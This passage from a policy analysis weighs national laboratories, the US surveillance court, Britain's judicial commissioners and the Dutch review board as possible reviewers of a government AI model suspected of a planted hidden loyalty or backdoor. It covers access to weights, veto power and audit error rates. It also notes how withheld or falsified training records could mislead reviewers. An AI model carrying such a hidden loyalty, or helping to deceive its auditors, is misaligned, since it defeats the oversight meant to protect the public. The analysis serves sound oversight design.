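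A quieter method is to change the rules. In August 2026 the Department of Energy issued new operating directives for its laboratories, plants and sites, according to its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). Nothing suggests that these were aimed at reviewers. But in 2018 the department used an ordinary order to restrict the nuclear safety board, and it has more control over laboratories it owns.

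The laboratories' ties to AI companies are a further difficulty. If the government built its model from OpenAI's technology, Los Alamos would be examining the work of its own partner. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such partnerships also spread sensitive data among more organisations, some with weaker security.

For the individual scientist, working for a contractor is a mixed blessing:

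| | Laboratory scientist | Civil servant | Board member with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss her? | The contractor | Her agency, usually only for a stated reason | Probably the president, at will |
| Where can she complain? | The Energy Department's whistleblower process, or a court in some cases | Usually the Merit Systems Protection Board | A court, with little chance after *Slaughter* |
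| How could a president stop her work without dismissing her? | Have the department suspend her clearance, cut the project or lean on the contractor | Have her agency reassign her or suspend her clearance | Leave other seats empty or suspend her clearance |

A reviewer employed by a laboratory's contractor has some distance from politics, since a president can't dismiss her directly. But a contractor that wants to keep its contract may dismiss her on the president's behalf, and she has less protection against her employer than most civil servants have against theirs.

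Laboratory directors have an unusual protection. Nobody, including the president's senior appointees, may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a director for giving professional views on the nuclear stockpile to the president or Congress. The text, in PolicyRisk's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, doesn't mention AI, doesn't cover ordinary scientists and sets no penalty for violations. Congress could fix all three. Such a law would probably be easier to defend in court than one protecting members of a board with veto power from removal, because it would protect people who aren't federal officers and would only be giving advice.

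Under another provision of the U.S. Code, the secretary is the only Energy Department official outside the NNSA with authority over the staff of NNSA contractors. Gil therefore couldn't order a Livermore reviewer to be lenient with a Genesis model. The secretary could, and so could the NNSA if the model were its own.

None of these laws would protect a reviewer's clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during World War II and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, where he argued against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the Commission, chaired by Lewis Strauss, revoked his clearance a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

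### Strong on access, weak on everything else

The laboratories could be very well suited to handling access to a classified model. They have staff cleared for the most sensitive secrets, places to run a large model safely and long experience of examining a rival laboratory's classified work. But they have no right to see another department's model. Congress would have to grant that right, and could borrow the rule from dual validation that the second team gets all the data. There would still be a shortage of people who can find a hidden loyalty in a model, although the laboratories would be better placed than a new board to train them.

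The laboratories have no power to block a deployment, and Congress would struggle to give it to them. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies, that private organisations may help federal agencies as long as an official makes the final decision. A veto held by a laboratory's contractor would fail that condition. A laboratory's report could still trigger a legal consequence, such as a waiting period, but Congress would need to word this carefully, or a court might treat the report as a veto.

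A laboratory is better protected from removal than another agency's red team, mainly because removing it takes time. But a president who wanted a more favorable finding quickly could still suspend clearances or stop its funding, whichever department had built the model. If the Pentagon had built it and the program's director were under suspicion, two laboratories with separate methods would be among the best inspectors available. If the Energy Department had built it, the laboratories should supply experts to another reviewer and leave the judgement to people the department doesn't pay.

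## Could judges with technical advisers do it?

Unlike the laboratories, judges can refuse the government permission to act and are safe from dismissal by a president. Federal judges keep their posts for life unless Congress impeaches and convicts them, and *Slaughter*, which concerned executive officials, didn't change this. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands all require judges, or boards that include former judges, to approve some secret intelligence work before it starts. These bodies have long experience of refusing requests from intelligence agencies, but none is known to have inspected the weights of a frontier model.

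### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created this court in 1978, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. The chief justice picks 11 federal trial judges from at least seven judicial circuits, according to the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Designation of judges*. They serve for up to seven years and can't serve again, according to the text on OpenJurist. About six seats therefore open during a four-year presidential term, and the president doesn't fill any of them.

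The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* describes how the court's judges approve wiretaps, searches and demands for business records in foreign intelligence cases. They usually hear only the government's side. The closest American precedent for approving an AI model is their work under Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, where they approve the rules for a whole program once a year rather than each target.

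Copying Section 702 also carries a risk, because court-approved surveillance can continue after the law lapses. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that the law was about to lapse because Congress hadn't acted. It lapsed on June 12, but the surveillance continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection go on until a certification runs out, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A court's approval of a national model should instead end on the day the program's legal authority does.

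How often the court modifies or denies applications depends on whether one counts drafts or final applications. The courts' administrators counted 257 proposed applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025. The judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. The U.S. Department of Justice sent Congress these figures with its own count, in which the judges modified only eight of that year's 254 final applications. The counts differ because the government must submit a draft at least seven days ahead, and it often revises or withdraws it when a judge objects.

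Judge James Boasberg, who served on the FISA court, rejects the charge that it is a rubber stamp. In Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, he says judges ask, for example, how agents know the target, and not his wife, will be using a computer. The older record looks much weaker. The Washington Times (2018) counted 21 rejections in the court's first 40 years or so, then 26 complete denials in 2017 alone. Part of that jump probably comes from the change in counting, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* goes back only to 2015.

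That year, Congress also required the court to name at least five outsiders who knew about privacy, intelligence or technology and could get clearances, according to PolicyRisk. A judge must appoint one of them when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless she finds that inappropriate. She may also appoint a person or an organisation to provide technical expertise in any case she hears, according to the text on CustomsMobile. A judge could use that second power to bring in people who audit models, but she would appoint them for one case at a time, and the executive would decide whether to clear them.

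### Judging from one side's account

The court is good at finding gaps in an application by asking questions, but an application can be complete and still be false. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email used in the process. The judges had missed these problems, which the inspector general found because he could read the FBI's files.

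A judge asked to approve a national model would be in a worse position than one asked to approve a wiretap. A wiretap application describes a person's behaviour in ordinary language, so a sceptical judge can think of questions. An application to deploy a model would consist largely of test results, which could be accurate but omit the test that mattered most.

The executive also controls what outsiders learn about the court's rulings. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in September that the administration was almost two weeks past the deadline. A month later Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misuse of Section 702. Laperruque's article is an opinion piece, and the public can't check his accusation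 without seeing the court's ruling. A court that refuses to approve a model should send its reasons directly to cleared members of Congress.

### Would approving a model be a judge's job?

Article III of the Constitution limits federal judges to "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes that the law can settle. In 1792 Congress told judges to decide which wounded veterans deserved pensions, subject to revision by the secretary of war. Several judges objected that this wasn't judicial work and that no executive official could overrule a court. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court let judges appoint an independent prosecutor but repeated that they generally can't take on executive or administrative duties.

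The surveillance court fits within these limits mainly because its work resembles issuing search warrants. Judges have always done that in private, after hearing one side, by applying a legal standard to facts about a particular person. The comparison is weaker for Section 702, because the judges approve rules without knowing the targets. A divided federal appeals court in Denver still rejected an Article III challenge to Section 702 in 2021, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

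The comparison is even weaker for approving a model, which involves no suspect and no search. Whether a model is safe enough to defend the power grid looks like a policy choice, and judges tend to defer to the president on military matters. A law that simply had judges decide whether a model was safe would probably fail, or else they would approve whatever the generals recommended.

A narrower law would have a better chance. Congress could forbid deployment without a court order, list the conditions for one and have the judge decide only whether the program had met them. No official could revise the ruling. The judge would also need to hear from someone opposing deployment, and after *Slaughter* an executive reviewer would be a poor choice for that role. A cleared advocate appointed by the court, with the right to appeal an approval, would be safer. Nobody knows whether such an advocate would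 make a deployment request a "controversy", so Congress should expect a lawsuit on that question.

### Britain's double lock

British law avoids this problem because its judicial commissioners don't sit as a court. A minister signs each of the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and a commissioner must then approve it. The government calls this the "double lock" in a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, rather than deciding afresh whether it is wise. Canada's intelligence commissioner similarly reviews whether ministers' conclusions are reasonable. In 2025 he approved 13 of 14 authorisations in full and one in part, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

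The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires every commissioner to be a current or former senior judge. The prime minister can't remove one mid-term without a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except for bankruptcy, disqualification as a company director or a prison sentence. Ministers can change many of the commissioners' duties by regulation, but not their power to approve or cancel warrants.

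The weak point is reappointment. Terms last only three years, and a new one needs a joint recommendation from several senior judges and the lord chancellor, a government minister. A government could let an awkward commissioner's term run out without giving a reason. A minister also provides the commissioners with whatever staff and equipment the minister considers necessary. For 2025–26 the home secretary gave their office, known as IPCO, £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before.

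IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists 13 refusals in 2024, out of roughly 7,200 requests in the categories where it counts refusals. The commissioners asked for clarification in another 93 cases and then approved most of them. The 0.2% refusal rate could mean that applicants are careful or that commissioners are lenient.

#### The Technology Advisory Panel

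Unlike the American court, the commissioners have a permanent group of technical advisers. Computer Weekly describes the group as six experts, including academics and former spies, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. In 2024 they joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and helped IPCO decide which uses of AI it should oversee. IPCO is mainly interested in how AI might worsen intrusions into privacy, not in whom a model serves.

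In April 2025 the panel published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a set of questions for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool. Some would be useful against a secret loyalty. They cover who may change a model's settings, where its data came from, whether anyone intervened by hand in training, and whether one model's output becomes training data for another. But the panel expects the information about training and testing to be in the model's documentation and the warrant papers, which the agency or its supplier would have written. It also notes that its questions have no correct answers and are not the legal test. A commissioner could follow all of this advice without anyone examining the model's weights.

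#### MI5 and Agent X

British law gives commissioners a right of access to any documents and information they require and to "apparatus, systems or other facilities", which would probably include a model's weights. But in 2023 the foreign secretary refused to hand over some documents, the first refusal by any public authority, and the commissioner didn't get them until September 2024.

Officials can also comply and give wrong answers. An MI5 officer told a BBC journalist that a man known as Agent X was working for the service, despite its policy of neither confirming nor denying such things. MI5 then assured the courts that it had kept to the policy. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry which found that MI5 had more than once given IPCO the same false assurance, although its own file contained evidence that should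 have raised doubts. The truth came out because the BBC had a recording. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, said such failings "undermine the entire basis of oversight". For a national model, the closest equivalent to the BBC's recording would be training logs that the program signed before anyone asked a question.

### The Dutch board

In the Netherlands, a technical expert sits on the review board itself, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), alongside two members with judicial experience. After a minister approves a hack or a wiretap, the intelligence services can't start until the board finds the approval lawful. The board checks whether the measure is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive that would work, and whether the paperwork is complete.

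In 2025 the board ruled on 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% the year before, according to TIB. The services got nearly 70% of those approved after revising them, often to target fewer people. That left about one request a week that the board would not accept in any form. The rejection rate is much higher than Britain's, though some of the rejections were for careless omissions.

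One case shows why the technical member matters. Dutch military intelligence asked permission to hack a target but didn't describe the specific technical risks. The board already knew of such risks from its own work, so it noticed the omission and rejected the request. A panel of lawyers might have missed it.

#### Did it slow the services down?

Both Dutch services complained that the 2017 law behind this system was obstructive, as TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament. Much of the complaint concerned what the law required rather than how long the board took to apply it, and the board's own figures don't suggest that it was slow. It settles about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval, and TIB (2025) reports that it handled a record 4,445 rulings the year before without delays. In urgent cases, a minister can approve an operation orally and the board reviews it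 afterwards, which happened in 2.9% of requests in 2025.

Parliament responded with a temporary law, in force since July 2024, for investigations of countries that run cyberattacks against the Netherlands. For some powers it replaced the board's advance approval with supervision by another body during and after the operation. It also let ministers appeal the board's rulings to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The defence minister appealed once and won, because the board had misunderstood how much data the operation would collect.

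That appeal is a good argument for allowing appeals against a reviewer of AI, who could easily misread a system as complicated as a frontier model. But the board now has to write out its reasoning on every legal point in case a minister challenges it, so some operations under the new law have taken longer to approve, even though the law was meant to help the services move faster. The services have used the law for only 1.5% of their requests, and the board thinks it is too early to judge the results.

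The board sometimes helps the services as well. In one long-running operation, it foresaw that it would have to reject an extension under the temporary law. It suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead and approved that request at once, because it wanted to avoid interrupting the operation during a possible appeal. This was sensible, but a reviewer of a disloyal model could be just as helpful for similarly good reasons.

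The government plans to merge the board with the body that supervises ongoing operations, under a new law expected in 2028. Both bodies want the merger because the body that approves an operation would then see what happened next. A reviewer of AI models also needs to see what happens after it gives approval.

### What a judge would need to rule on a model

At the end of 2025, the Dutch board had 17 staff, a budget of €2.15 million and its own room for state secrets. That is enough to read about 90 applications a week, but not to audit one frontier model. A court would need permanent auditors who knew the program's systems before a case began and had their own computers at the program's site. At the $400,000 each assumed earlier for government testers, 20 auditors would cost $8 million a year. They should only test the program's claims and answer the judge's questions, because a court that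 opened its own investigations would start to resemble an executive agency.

The judge would also need a question that the law can answer. Nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor, so if the program had to prove it, every model would fail. If the opponent had to prove a hidden loyalty, almost every disloyal model would pass. Suppose one model in 20 is disloyal, an audit flags 40% of disloyal models, and it also wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The chance that a flagged model is really disloyal is then

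$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 17\%$$

A judge who required proof that disloyalty was more likely than not would approve this model. A second independent audit that also flagged it would raise the chance of disloyalty to 46%, still short of that standard, and a third would raise it to 77%. A clean audit would also settle little, lowering the chance only from 5% to about 3.4%. The numbers are invented, but any audit with similar error rates would leave a judge with the same difficulty.

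A workable test would therefore rely mostly on facts that judges are used to deciding, and use a low standard for the rest:

| Question for the judge | Main evidence | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditors get everything the law lists? | Signed records of each request and delivery | No approval until they do |
| Is the model for deployment the one they examined? | Hashes of the weights and of the whole configuration | No approval |
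| Has the program explained every serious anomaly? | Its written answers and the auditors' replies | More tests, within a deadline |
| Is the model free of reasonable suspicion of a hidden loyalty? | Audit results, with the auditors' known error rates | No approval for uses that nobody could reverse |

Lawyers routinely argue about whether one side has withheld documents, and judges can punish a party that has. A program hiding a loyalty planted in its model would have to withhold or falsify the training records that might reveal it. A judge would catch a refusal to hand over records, but a falsified record could still deceive the court, as MI5's assurances did.

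### Hard to dismiss, easy to mislead

Courts can order officials to produce evidence, but the American surveillance court mostly works from what the government submits, and no judge could learn much from a model's weights. A court could do well on access if it had permanent auditors and the access rights listed earlier. Without them, it would do worse than a laboratory or a technical board because it wouldn't know what evidence was missing.

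Requiring a judge's consent would be a strong form of blocking power, and the Dutch figures suggest that judges could rule quickly once an audit was finished. But this works only if the executive asks for consent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised surveillance inside the United States without the court's approval. Phone companies helped, and in 2008 Congress shielded them from lawsuits. A program that owned its model and chips wouldn't need even that much outside help. Giving the court a share of the key to the model's weights would make the court harder to bypass.

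Federal judges are the best protected from removal of all the candidates. A president can't fire them, and can't pack the surveillance court directly because the chief justice chooses its members. But a president could withhold clearances from the court's auditors and advisers. The judges could still refuse applications if that happened, and the safest course would be a law under which an application fails unless the court's own experts have been able to examine the model.
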